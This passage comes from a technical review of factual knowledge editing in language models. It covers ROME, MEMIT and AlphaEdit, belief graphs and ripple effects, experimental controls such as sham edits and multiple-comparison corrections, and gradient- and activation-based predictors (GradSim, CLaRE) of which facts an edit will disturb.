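| Park and Jo | Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | Successful edits (99 of 100) | 6% | 41% |
| *Revisiting Ripple Effects* | Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | All 839 | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| *Revisiting Ripple Effects* | Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | All 839 | 60.5% | 55.7% |
| *Revisiting Ripple Effects* | Llama 3 8B, JNO | All 839 | 72.1% | 72.4% |

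MEMIT on Llama 3 has two logical generalization scores, 19% and 58.3%. The higher score comes from an experiment in which every method also edited related facts that should change, which made questions like those in RippleEdits easier for the model.

Park and Jo warn against comparing scores that cover only successful edits, because different methods succeed on different edits. They tested masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks over several steps instead of producing one token after another. MEMIT often failed on these models if the new answer was more than one token long, so they developed a correction. On a model called LLaDA, it raised the share of successful edits from 18% to 58%, but the logical generalization score fell from 33% to 14%. The 14% score included many edits, generally harder ones, that had failed without the correction. On the nine edits that had logical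 generalization tests and succeeded both with and without the correction, the score was 33% both ways. On a second model, Dream, the score fell from 50% to 22%, but the difference disappeared on the eight edits that succeeded both ways. These samples are too small to prove that the correction does no harm, but they show that a change in which edits are counted can produce the entire apparent decline. Cohen and colleagues' scores have the same weakness because they also covered only successful edits.

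Scoring every requested edit creates a different bias, because failed edits can improve a method's score on relation specificity. An edit that does nothing cannot disturb other facts. JNO, for example, skipped 31 of the 839 edits to Llama 3. The fairest comparison uses only edits that succeeded under every method and also reports each method's success rate.

### When the edited fact is in the prompt

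Some damage appears only when the prompt mentions the edited subject, and CounterFact's specificity prompts don't mention it. After an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, for example, a specificity prompt might be about another Paris landmark. If the edit is triggered by the Louvre's name, as a ROME edit is, such a prompt may never activate it.

In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues extended the benchmark to cover this case, calling the new version CounterFact+. It places a statement of the edited fact before the usual specificity prompt. For example, the prompt might state that the Louvre is in Rome, then begin a sentence about a different landmark for the model to complete. They found large side effects that the existing specificity tests had missed, and used KL divergence to measure shifts too small to change the answer. Cohen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that editing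 methods have low specificity.

The edge from u to v in a belief graph may therefore depend on whether u appears in the prompt. A sentence that puts the Louvre in Rome might also influence an unedited model, so the unedited model needs to answer the same prompt for comparison.

Ordinary specificity scores also need to be compared with those of the unedited model. Park and Jo measured how often LLaDA completed CounterFact's specificity prompts with the correct answer. It did so about 18% of the time before editing and about 19% after 500 edits, so the low score after editing is not evidence that the edits did damage.

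### Side effects that nobody listed in advance

A fixed list of questions can reveal only side effects that its questions cover. RippleBench, which sorts its questions by their distance in meaning from the edited subject, covers a wider range but still relies on a fixed list. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-step method that uses language models to look for differences between an original model and a modified one, then tests each suggested difference on fresh responses.

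1. Sort a large collection of prompts into groups on similar subjects.
2. Collect both models' responses to the same prompts, setting some prompts aside for testing.
3. Show GPT-5 about 20 pairs of responses from one group and ask it to describe in plain language how the two models differ. The description is a hypothesis.
4. Give the hypothesis to another language model, along with one response at a time from the prompts set aside. Without knowing which model wrote the response, this judge rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the original model.
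5. Test whether the ratings distinguish the two models better than chance, with a correction for the number of hypotheses.
6. Summarize the themes that recur among the hypotheses that pass.

The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random response from the original model gets a higher rating than a random response from the modified model, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rankings of the two sets of ratings, gives a p-value for each hypothesis.

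With many hypotheses, some will get low p-values by luck. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of M hypotheses from smallest to largest and finds the last position i at which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / M) × 0.05

It accepts every hypothesis up to that position. This is meant to keep false discoveries to an average of at most 5% of the accepted hypotheses.

To check that the method could find a known change, Pope and colleagues told one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with a copy without that instruction. They ignored hypotheses from the group of prompts about the persona itself. In all four runs for each persona, at least one of the remaining groups led to a hypothesis that identified the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. The average AUC was 0.94 on new prompts from the same group and 0.88 on other groups. But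 a persona can affect almost everything a model writes, so this test can't show how often the method would miss a small side effect.

They then compared Llama 3 8B before and after ten ROME edits. Over three runs, they validated an average of 41 of 135 hypotheses from statements about personality and values, 37 of 50 from unfinished Wikipedia sentences, and 13 of 15 from questions about common misconceptions. The edited model often drifted from the subject of the prompt to politics in Belarus, Albania or the USSR, and tended to describe entertainers as political figures. The new answer in one edit was Tirana, the capital of Albania, so this looks like a side effect of the edits' content. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception, which is harder to trace to any of the edited facts. A standard test based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change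 in the model's values or personality.

A validated hypothesis helps to tell the models apart, but parts of it may still be wrong. Pope and colleagues also made all ten edits before looking for differences, so they could link a difference to a particular edit only by the difference's subject matter. To add such side effects to a belief graph, they would have to repeat the procedure after each edit. At their average cost of $0.09 per hypothesis, 200 hypotheses for each of FEVER's 10,444 claims would cost about $188,000.

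### Controls for an edge

A measured change might be due to chance, wording or the editing procedure itself, so it is not yet good evidence that editing u affects v.

Repeating an edit is one way to check whether an inferred edge is reliable. MEMIT, for example, computes the new value from prompts that begin with random text, so two attempts at the same edit can produce different weights. An edge that appears in all ten of ten repetitions is more trustworthy than one that appears in two. Hase and colleagues measured retain rates on five models trained from different random starting points, but they report only one belief graph for each dataset. Pope and colleagues ran their whole procedure three times, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects* averages its main results over three random seeds.

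Each probe also needs several wordings. Researchers could ask it in, say, five ways before the edit, discard it if the answers disagree, and draw an edge only if most of the answers change afterwards. Hase and colleagues reworded some of their edited facts, but not the probes in their graphs. RippleEdits uses a single handwritten template for each relation, so each probe has only one wording, apart from subject aliasing. Pope and colleagues come closest to this control, because they test each hypothesis on prompts that were not used to generate it.

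A sham edit applies the editing procedure but asks for the answer that the model already gives. For example, an editor could set DiCaprio's citizenship to the United States when the model already gives that answer. If v changes, a change in his citizenship can't be the reason. None of these studies appears to have used a sham edit. Pope and colleagues compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, and validated none of the 135 hypotheses about its personality and values. This suggests that their method doesn't find differences everywhere, but comparing a model with itself would have been a stricter test, because these two models really were different.

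A sham edit may hardly alter the weights if the model is already confident of the target answer, because the editor has almost nothing to correct. A real edit would then look harmful simply because it was larger. To avoid this, researchers could scale up the sham edit until it changes the weights as much as a real one does, or add a random change of the same size.

Finally, a belief graph involves many comparisons. FEVER has 109 million possible edges, so a test with a false positive rate of 1% could produce about 1.1 million edges by chance. Hase and colleagues found 1.88 million edges and don't appear to have corrected for multiple comparisons. Among the studies discussed here, only that of Pope and colleagues seems to have used such a correction to decide which side effects were real, and it had at most 135 hypotheses in each set.

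The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so an edge in FEVER would need a p-value below about 5 in 10 billion. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is much less demanding if there are many real edges. It would accept 1.88 million edges if their p-values were all about 0.0009 or less.

Sham edits could supply those p-values. After each one, researchers would ask the model about every probe to learn how much each answer tends to move when no belief has changed. About 1,200 sham edits would be enough to estimate p-values as low as 0.0009. Every edge into the same probe can use the same comparison, so the sham edits would add only about 11% to the 10,444 edits the FEVER graph already requires.

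## Why changing one fact moves another

A model uses the same weights for many facts, which partly explains the edges that survive these controls. A simple formula gives the approximate effect of a small training step on every probe fact, and another formula gives the exact effect of a ROME edit on the output of the edited layer.

### Overlapping gradients

Let θ be the list of all the model's weights, and let s_u be the model's score for an answer about fact u, such as the log-probability of "Syria" as Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship. With ∇s_u for the gradient of this score, one step of training on this answer changes the weights to

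θ′ = θ + η ∇s_u

where η, the step size, is a small positive number. Now let s_v be the score for an answer about a probe fact v. Each weight's contribution to the change in s_v is roughly the change in the weight times the sensitivity of s_v to that weight. Adding up these contributions gives the inner product of the two gradients, so

s_v(θ′) − s_v(θ) ≈ η ∇s_v · ∇s_u

Suppose a model has only two weights, with ∇s_u = (3, 1) and ∇s_v = (1, 2). The inner product is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, so changing the weights by 0.01∇s_u raises s_v by about 0.05. If ∇s_v were (1, −3), the inner product would be zero and s_v would hardly change. Editing one fact can therefore leave another almost unchanged even when both depend on the same weights, as long as the effects of the weight changes cancel.

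Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this effect into three factors. Let π(v) be the model's probabilities for every possible next token after the prompt for v. After one step of training on u,

Δ log π(v) ≈ −η A(v) K(v, u) G(u)

- G(u) is the gap between the model's prediction for u and the training target. For the standard loss, it is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the target token's entry.
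- K(v, u) is a table of inner products between the gradients of the logits for v and the gradients of the logits for u.
- A(v) converts changes in the logits for v into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) calls these the prediction gap, similarity and normalization. The leftover error shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter.

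The formula covers a single token, but many answers are longer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, therefore analyzes only the first token of each response.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that this kind of influence may explain some hallucinations. After fine-tuning, a model might answer question A with facts from the training answer to question B, which would be a collateral change in a belief graph.

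Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, provide some evidence that K matters in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter image-and-text model to solve jigsaw puzzles, using either data with only the answers or data with written-out reasoning. The K values between the training data and the model's earlier tasks were much larger for the answer-only data. On a test of finding objects from a description, the model's score fell from 88.8 to 6.1 after 200 steps on answers alone, but only to 74.2 after 4,100 steps on reasoning written by GPT-4o. The two kinds of data differ in other ways too, so this is a correlation, but it is in the direction expected from the formula.

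### Why the edges have a direction

An inner product is the same in either order. Zhang and colleagues point out that making u's answer more likely therefore has the same marginal effect on v's answer as making v's answer more likely has on u's. If nothing else affected the result, every edge in a belief graph would run both ways.

Side effects can differ between the two directions partly because an edit and a probe usually concern different answers. Editing DiCaprio's citizenship raises the score of "Syria", and the experimenter checks the score of "English" as his language. Editing his language might raise the score of "Arabic", and the experimenter checks the score of "United States" as his citizenship. These tests involve different pairs of gradients, so the symmetry within each pair doesn't require their results to match. True-or-false beliefs don't have this problem, because making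 "false" more likely is the same as making "true" less likely.

Even then, confidence can give an edge a direction. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 99% for statement u and 55% for v. The margin is the logit for "true" minus the logit for "false", so an answer flips when its margin crosses zero. Suppose a full-strength training step lowers the edited statement's margin by 1 and the other's by 0.1. Each step's actual strength is proportional to the prediction gap, which is the probability the model still gives to "true". The results below assume that each edit stops as soon as its target flips.

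| Edit | Steps needed | Probability of "true" for the edited statement | Probability of "true" for the other statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 6 | 99% → 40% | 55% → 43% |
| v | 1 | 55% → 41% | 99% → 98.9% |

Editing u flips v, but editing v leaves u almost unchanged, so a graph of flips has an edge only from u to v. The overlap is the same in both directions, but a firm belief takes more training to change and is harder to flip by accident. Edges should therefore tend to run from firm beliefs to weak ones, even if neither belief bears on the other.

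The training algorithm can also break the symmetry. Hase and colleagues built their FEVER graph with AdamW, which rescales the change to each weight. On its first step, AdamW moves nearly every weight by about the same amount, however large or small that weight's gradient is. The effect of editing u on v then depends on the sizes and signs of the entries in v's gradient, but only on the signs in u's, so swapping the two facts gives a different result.

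Finally, the formula describes one small step. The gradients change as the weights do, so after many steps the overlap between two facts may be quite different from its starting value. In experiments on handwritten digits, Ren found that the size of K stayed relatively stable during training. That is encouraging, but an edit that pushes one answer as far as it will go may move the weights further from where the gradients were measured.

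### How a ROME edit spreads

The formula becomes simpler if training changes only one matrix. In a feed-forward layer, let k be the key for some text and W the matrix that turns keys into outputs, so that the output is Wk. At a single position in the text, the gradient of s_u with respect to W is a_u k_uᵀ, where a_u shows how the score responds to the layer's output. The inner product of two such gradients is

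(a_u · a_v)(k_u · k_v)

Training on u thus moves v only if their keys overlap and their answers respond to the same changes in the layer's output.

ROME calculates the new matrix directly from two vectors, rather than taking a gradient step on W. The first is the subject's key, k\*, which Meng and colleagues compute by averaging over short random passages that end with the subject's name. The second is a new output, y\*, which they find by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer. The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes a sentence such as "Leonardo DiCaprio is a".

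The edit must change the layer's output at k\* by d = y\* − Wk\*. Many matrices D would do this when added to W. ROME chooses the one that disturbs other keys least on average, which means minimizing the average of |Dk|² over a large sample of keys, subject to Dk\* = d. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over that sample. It records how strongly each pair of entries in a key tends to be active together, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector Λ to enforce the constraint, gives

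DC = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore D = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The requirement that Dk\* = d then fixes Λ as d / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). For a probe fact with key k, the layer's output changes by

Dk = p d, where p = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

At the edited key, p = 1. At every other key, the edit adds the same vector d multiplied by that key's value of p, which can range from a large fraction to zero or below.

For example, let the edited key be (1, 0), and let two probe facts, v and w, have the keys (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). If C is the identity matrix, then C⁻¹k\* = (1, 0), so v receives 0.8 of the edit and w receives none. If the two entries of a key instead tend to be active together, so that C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], then C⁻¹k\* is proportional to (1, −0.5). The share for v falls to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the share for w falls to −0.5.

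| Fact | Key | Share of the edit, C = identity | Share of the edit, C with correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| v | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| w | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 |

The second edit moves w away from the new value. It is still the better edit if the second C is accurate, because its average squared disturbance across typical keys is 25% lower. The model, the edited fact and the probes are the same in both cases, but a graph might have an edge to v but not to w under the first estimate of C, and edges to both under the second. Someone who saw only the graphs could mistake this for a difference between two models.

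An edit is especially likely to change other facts about the same subject. ROME reads the key at the last token of the subject's name. In "Leonardo DiCaprio was born in the year", the model reaches that token before the words about his birth, so the key is nearly the same as for his citizenship. p is therefore close to 1, and the layer's output shifts by almost all of d. The model's answer about his birth year stays the same only if the later layers ignore d when the question is about birth years. This helps explain ROME's low relation specificity in Cohen and colleagues' tests. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues also measured larger shifts for facts with the same subject in small models trained on invented facts (*Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, 2025).

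### Superposition: more facts than directions

A ROME edit would not affect any other subject if p were zero for all of them. That is impossible in a layer that handles more subjects than its keys have entries, because a space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. It can contain many more directions that are nearly perpendicular, and a network can use them, with some interference between them. Interpretability researchers call this superposition.

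*Knowledge in Superposition* measures the interference directly by calculating p for every pair of 128 facts that all 11 of its models could complete correctly. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and also included Llama 3 and 3.1. Different facts overlapped in every layer of every model. Most values of p were close to zero, but a few were very large. Within each model family, the values clustered more tightly around zero in larger models. Later layers generally had more overlap than earlier ones.

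Some of this follows from the way p is defined. Dividing by C evens out the directions that keys use most, so two random keys should be almost perpendicular by this measure. Their typical overlap would be roughly one divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key. For GPT-J, whose keys have 16,384 entries, that is about 0.8%. Larger models should have smaller overlaps just because their keys have more entries. The large overlaps are more informative, because chance would rarely produce them.

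In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs of facts have a p of 1.00 in both directions. One is the native languages of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit in this layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French. Another is the makers of Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1. The next largest value is 0.13, for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000.

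In all seven pairs with the strongest overlaps, the two names end in the same letters or digits. This is a simpler explanation for the overlaps than the one in *Knowledge in Superposition*, which takes them as a sign that the facts are closely related. The key comes from the last token of the name, and GPT-J's first feed-forward layer runs alongside attention, so it has no information about the earlier tokens. Two names with the same last token should have identical keys in that layer, whatever they refer to. For example, the Honda and the version of Windows are hardly related, but both names end in "2000". These pairs are therefore better evidence of shared storage than of related meaning. Deeper layers, where ROME edits are usually made, combine information from the whole name and may behave differently.

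Edges can also have a direction without any difference in confidence. In GPT-2 Small, editing the maker of Mac OS X 10.1 would pass on 0.94 of the shift to Windows 8.1, but editing the maker of Windows 8.1 would pass on only 0.82 to Mac OS X 10.1. The numerator of p is the same in both directions, so the difference comes from the denominator, which depends only on the key of the edited fact.

Overlaps of less than 1% matter little after one edit, but they add up over many. If the contributions had random signs, 10,000 edits with a typical overlap of 0.8% would shift an unrelated fact by about 80% as much as a single edit aimed directly at it. In a test with repeated ROME edits on GPT-J, the model's confidence in unrelated facts declined until it lost them. In a belief graph, these small shifts don't accumulate because each edit starts from the original weights. The graph's edges therefore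 come mainly from the few large overlaps and from answers that were already close to flipping.

### How AlphaEdit protects other facts

ROME keeps the average disturbance small, but it doesn't protect any particular fact. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to reduce the disturbance to zero for a large set of facts. They compute a key for each of 100,000 triples from Wikipedia, then construct a projection matrix P that removes the part of a vector that lies in the directions those keys use. The edit multiplied by P has no effect on a preserved key k₀, because Pk₀ = 0.

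Each of a layer's keys has only several thousand entries, so 100,000 preserved keys would normally span every direction and leave none free for the edit. Fang and colleagues therefore use directions in which the preserved keys have very small components. They find the eigenvectors of the sum of k₀k₀ᵀ over the preserved keys k₀, and treat those with eigenvalues below 0.01 as free.

For a single edit, their solution changes the layer's output at key k by p d, with

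p = (k\*ᵀPk) / (1 + k\*ᵀPk\*)

This is ROME's formula with P in place of C⁻¹, plus a 1 in the denominator that comes from a penalty on large edits. In the earlier example, if the penalty is small enough to ignore, preserving w limits the edit to the first entry of the key, so w receives nothing and v still receives 0.8. If v is preserved instead, the edit has to be perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6). It must then be larger to move the edited fact by the full amount, and w receives −1.33. Protecting v therefore makes the side effect on w worse.

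Several kinds of side effect can remain after the projection. The projection does not guarantee that facts whose keys are outside the sample will stay the same. Preserved facts can also shift slightly, because their keys still have small components in the free directions. Other facts about the edited subject are the hardest to protect, because their keys are nearly the same as the edited fact's key, and a matrix cannot give the same key both its old output and a new one. Even a preserved fact can change if the prompt mentions the edited subject, because attention can carry the subject's altered state to later tokens.

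AlphaEdit's measured side effects are smaller than those of older methods but far from zero. On CounterFact, Llama 3's specificity score fell from 89.48% to 67.88% after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, compared with 51.56% after the same number of MEMIT edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the AlphaEdit experiment and got 68.96%. They found that the method remained stable up to 3,000 edits, as Fang and colleagues had reported, but performance declined after about 5,000. Heavy editing also made models worse at refusing unsafe requests, a behaviour that a sample of factual triples isn't designed to protect. Suresh and Hariharan point out that AlphaEdit computes its projection once, from a fixed sample, so the guarantee doesn't extend to everything else the model knows.

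These scores come from thousands of edits in a row and don't show the effect of a single edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, looked at individual pairs of facts and found that AlphaEdit still moved other facts, generally more when the model represented them similarly to the edited fact. AlphaEdit therefore seems to remove only some of the edges caused by shared storage.

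### Why overlap rarely produces the right new answer

These formulas describe how far an edit spreads, but not why an entailed fact would change to its correct new value. When a ROME edit changes DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, every probe receives some multiple of the same vector d, which was found by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Syria" to a question about citizenship. The search involved no question about currency, so if the model answers "Syrian pound" to one, that is because of what its later layers do with d, whether by lookup or mere association.

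Often d never reaches the place where the model needs it. The question "What is the currency of the country of citizenship of the lead actor in *Titanic*?" doesn't contain DiCaprio's name. The edited layer receives the key for *Titanic*, which probably has little overlap with k\*, so the edit gives the model almost no push towards the new correct answer. Reversed statements have the same problem, and Meng and colleagues note that the associations ROME edits are directional. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, a question about famous landmarks in Paris gives the layer the key for Paris, and the edit was not designed to change the layer's output for that key.

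Gradient overlap could in principle produce the right answer, if training on "Syria" raised the probability of "Syrian pound" enough for it to overtake the dollar and stay ahead of every other currency. But the largest overlap may be with the wrong answer. Qin and colleagues found that, for a question about DiCaprio's language, the edit's gradient was much more similar to the gradient for "Syria" than to the gradient for "Arabic". This fits the models' tendency to answer "Syria".

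Overlap would give the right currency after any change of citizenship only if it matched the real pairing of countries and currencies, with "Japan" favouring the yen and "India" favouring the rupee. A model that looks up the currency from the country would have roughly this pattern, because the weights that determine the country would also affect the currency. Large gradient overlap therefore doesn't rule out inference. Editing DiCaprio's citizenship to several countries would be a better test than measuring the overlap once. If the currency changes correctly each time, the model is at least using an association specific to each country, and general damage to the weights becomes a very unlikely explanation.

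## Predicting side effects from gradients and activations

Building a belief graph by editing takes one edit for every belief and a query for almost every ordered pair. If a score calculated from the unedited model could predict which beliefs would affect each other, researchers could skip most of that work. They could also decide before an edit which facts to protect and which to check afterwards. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) gives a similar reason for wanting predictions in unlearning, where developers train a model to lose certain knowledge. Damage to other knowledge becomes visible only after training, so comparing many possible runs takes a lot of compute.

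Such scores also test the shared-storage explanation of side effects. If most edges come from overlap in how the model stores facts, a measure of that overlap should predict them, even between unrelated facts. The two main scores are GradSim, which compares gradients, and CLaRE, which compares hidden states.

### GradSim

GradSim, from Qin and colleagues, is the cosine of the angle between two facts' gradients. If P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, then for an edited fact x and a probe fact y,

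GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

The cosine is the inner product of the gradients divided by the product of their lengths. The inner product alone gives the approximate effect of a small training step. For the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 2), the cosine is 5 / (√10 × √5), or about 0.71. If the second gradient were ten times longer, the probe fact would be ten times as sensitive to the edit, but the cosine would still be 0.71. GradSim therefore measures whether two facts depend on the weights in similar ways, but not how easily either fact changes.

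The formula uses the answers from before the edit, so the score also doesn't depend on the new answer. For example, Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship and language have the same GradSim score whether an edit makes him Syrian or British.

Qin and colleagues calculated GradSim for pairs of facts from the RippleEdits benchmark, mostly from the subset about popular subjects, which models are more likely to know about. They made the edits with ROME and MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and measured three things:

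- the share of 50 sampled answers that contained the correct new answer
- the gain in the log-probability of the correct new answer
- the same gain divided by the gain for the edited fact, to allow for some edits being harder than others

GradSim correlated positively with these measures across models and editing methods, and the highest correlation was 0.85. The results formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to edits that succeeded and edits that failed. If GradSim also differs between the clusters, that difference could account for part of the correlation, so a correlation among successful edits alone would be more informative.

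These results come from the four kinds of RippleEdits probe whose answers should change. In an appendix, Qin and colleagues report no significant correlation for the other two kinds, preservation and relation specificity, whose answers should stay the same. They take this to confirm that GradSim is relevant specifically where an edit should have consequences. But this result is hard to reconcile with their shared-storage hypothesis, which implies that GradSim should predict collateral changes too.

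This may be because they measured the direction of each change as well as its size. Overlap could make some unrelated answers more likely and others less likely, which would leave no overall trend even if greater overlap caused larger changes. Baser and colleagues later measured only the size of the change and found correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 with GradSim, although they used different facts and mostly different models.

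*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* provides a separate test, using GPT-J and five editing methods. It divides edits into three equal groups by how similar their gradients are to those of nearby facts, counting only the weights in the edited layer. For most of the methods, edits with higher similarity had more correct new answers on the facts that should change. Similarity was less strongly associated with damage to other facts. This is some independent evidence that gradient similarity predicts entailed changes better than collateral ones.

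### Three failures

Qin and colleagues used GradSim to study three ways edits go wrong. The first involves negation. For example, when asked which country DiCaprio is *not* a citizen of, the edited models answered Syria. Over many facts, the log-probabilities of a statement and its negation changed almost proportionally, and the two had very similar gradients. A belief graph would have a strong edge between them, but making one more probable would also make the other more probable, when it should do the opposite.

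In the second, the edit's new answer leaks into other questions, as when the model says that DiCaprio speaks "Syria". In these cases, the edit typically had greater gradient similarity to the leaked answer ("Syria") than to the correct one ("Arabic"), and the edited model did about equally well at producing both.

Baichuan is a model trained in Chinese and English. When Qin and colleagues edited facts in one language and questioned the model in the other, the edits mostly failed to carry over, and most GradSim scores were close to zero. This suggests that a graph of the model's beliefs would need separate nodes for a fact in Chinese and the same fact in English, often with no edge between them.

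The language failures occur with very low GradSim, but the negation failure occurs with very high GradSim. Both results fit the shared-storage explanation. The paper's abstract associates all three failures with very low GradSim, which is wrong for negation.

GradSim would be less useful if it depended heavily on how a fact is worded. Qin and colleagues compared three wordings of the claim that the currency of DiCaprio's country is the Syrian pound, and found that the gradient in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers was nearly the same size for all three. This is weak evidence that wording matters little to GradSim, because gradients of the same size can point in different directions, and another fact might produce the same sizes across the layers.

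### CLaRE

A gradient has an entry for every weight, so each fact's gradient takes up about 32 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Storing the gradients for the 11,427 facts in Baser and colleagues' corpus would take about 367 terabytes. Their alternative, CLaRE (Critical Layer Representation Entanglement), needs about 16 kilobytes per fact.

CLaRE depends on a technique called causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to find where a model retrieves facts. Researchers add noise to the subject's name until the model loses the right answer, then restore one hidden state at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. The layers with the largest effect are the critical layers. To calculate a CLaRE score:

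1. Run the model on the prompt for each fact, stopping at the last critical layer.
2. Take the hidden state h at the last token of the subject's name.
3. Calculate the cosine of the two hidden states.

CLaRE(i, j) = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (|hᵢ| |hⱼ|)

This should predict the side effects of ROME and similar methods, because the share of a ROME edit that reaches a probe fact depends on how much the two facts' keys overlap, and the keys come from the same token. However, ROME's formula adjusts the overlap for the directions that keys use most, and CLaRE does not. *Knowledge in Superposition* found that in the last layer of Llama 3, the angles between the keys of different facts cluster around 90 degrees after this adjustment but not before it. CLaRE might therefore predict side effects better with the same adjustment, at least for ROME.

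Baser and colleagues tested CLaRE on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 with five editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and RECT and PRUNE, which are meant to limit the damage from editing. For each model, they chose 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a probe fact. They measured the distance between the probe's logits before and after the edit, and the absolute change in the log-probability of its original answer. They calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that pairs with higher CLaRE scores always had larger side effects. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the five methods.

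| Model | Measure of side effect | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Log-probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | Logit distance | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | Logit distance | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 | Log-probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama 3 | Logit distance | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE did better in every case, and its correlations were 62.2% higher on average. The advantage was largest on Llama 3, mainly because GradSim did worse there.

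The Llama 3 figures are uncertain, though. Baser and colleagues also calculated the correlation with logit distance at every layer, using the same pairs and methods. There, the correlations for Llama 3 are only 0.62 to 0.71 at the last critical layer and not appreciably higher at any other, so the 0.80 to 0.88 in the main comparison should be impossible. The appendices don't explain the discrepancy, and one repeats the lower figures. The two analyses also disagree on the other two models, by up to 0.11. CLaRE still beats GradSim on Llama 3 with the lower figures, but by a smaller margin.

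Performance is similar across a broad range of layers. The last critical layer came within one percentage point of the best layer for every model and method. Choosing the layer a third of the way through the model lowered performance by at most 1.43 points, so a user can skip causal tracing. This similarity also means that the results don't identify any single layer as the place where a fact is stored.

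In tests on seven models, CLaRE was on average 2.74 times as fast as GradSim and used 2.85 times less memory at its peak. It took almost exactly the same time, about 0.3 seconds per pair, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters as on one with 8 billion, so fixed overheads probably account for most of that time, and the advantage may be greater for a large corpus. CLaRE needs to process each fact only once, after which all 65 million comparisons between the 11,427 facts are quick. It uses less than a millionth of the storage that full gradients would need, but Baser and colleagues note that other researchers have found ways to compress gradients, although calculating them still requires an extra pass through the model.

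### Entanglement graphs

Baser and colleagues used CLaRE to build a graph of the whole corpus for each of the three models, joining two facts if their score was above 0.7. They chose this threshold because side effects were small below about 0.7 and grew sharply above it. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and they speculate that facts within this angle share circuits in the model, though they say this needs more investigation.

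The edges in these entanglement graphs are predictions, although the graphs look like belief graphs. Baser and colleagues say that a fact "affects" 1,257 others because its score with each of them is above 0.7, not because they edited it and saw 1,257 answers change.

Whether a fact appears to be a hub depends heavily on the model. In GPT-J, the most connected fact is Kate Winslet's British citizenship, with 1,257 connections, or 11% of the corpus. The next three are Audrey Hepburn's places of burial, birth and death, with more than 1,200 connections each. Mark Wahlberg's American citizenship is fifth, and Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship is seventh, with 1,178. In the other models, the most connected facts are about heads of government. The fact about Spain's has 296 connections in GPT-2 XL, and the one about Poland's has only 89 in Llama 3.

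Baser and colleagues also used an algorithm to divide the graphs into clusters of closely connected facts. One cluster in GPT-J has 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its edges join facts about different subjects. They take this as evidence of substantial interference between subjects and suggest that an editor changing one fact in a cluster should protect the others.

That percentage is less striking than it sounds, because more than 99% of the possible edges in the cluster would join different subjects if the facts were evenly divided, at about three per subject. The 12.1% of edges that join facts about the same subject are therefore many more than chance would produce, even allowing for some subjects having more facts than others. In a smaller GPT-2 XL cluster, with 54 facts about nine subjects, only 29.4% of the edges join different subjects. Different subjects may also still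 be related, as the 50 most connected facts in GPT-J are all about actors and singers.

### Similar wording or shared storage?

CLaRE may partly measure how similarly two prompts are worded. The corpus has only 212 prompt formats, with an average of 54 facts each. In "The place of birth of Audrey Hepburn is", the relation comes before the name, so the hidden state at "Hepburn" can contain information from the words "place of birth". Two facts in this format may have similar hidden states partly because their prompts begin with the same words.

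The opposite problem arises when the name comes first, as in "Louis XVII of France died in the city of". Any two prompts that begin with his name have identical hidden states at the name, so their CLaRE score is 1 regardless of the text that follows.

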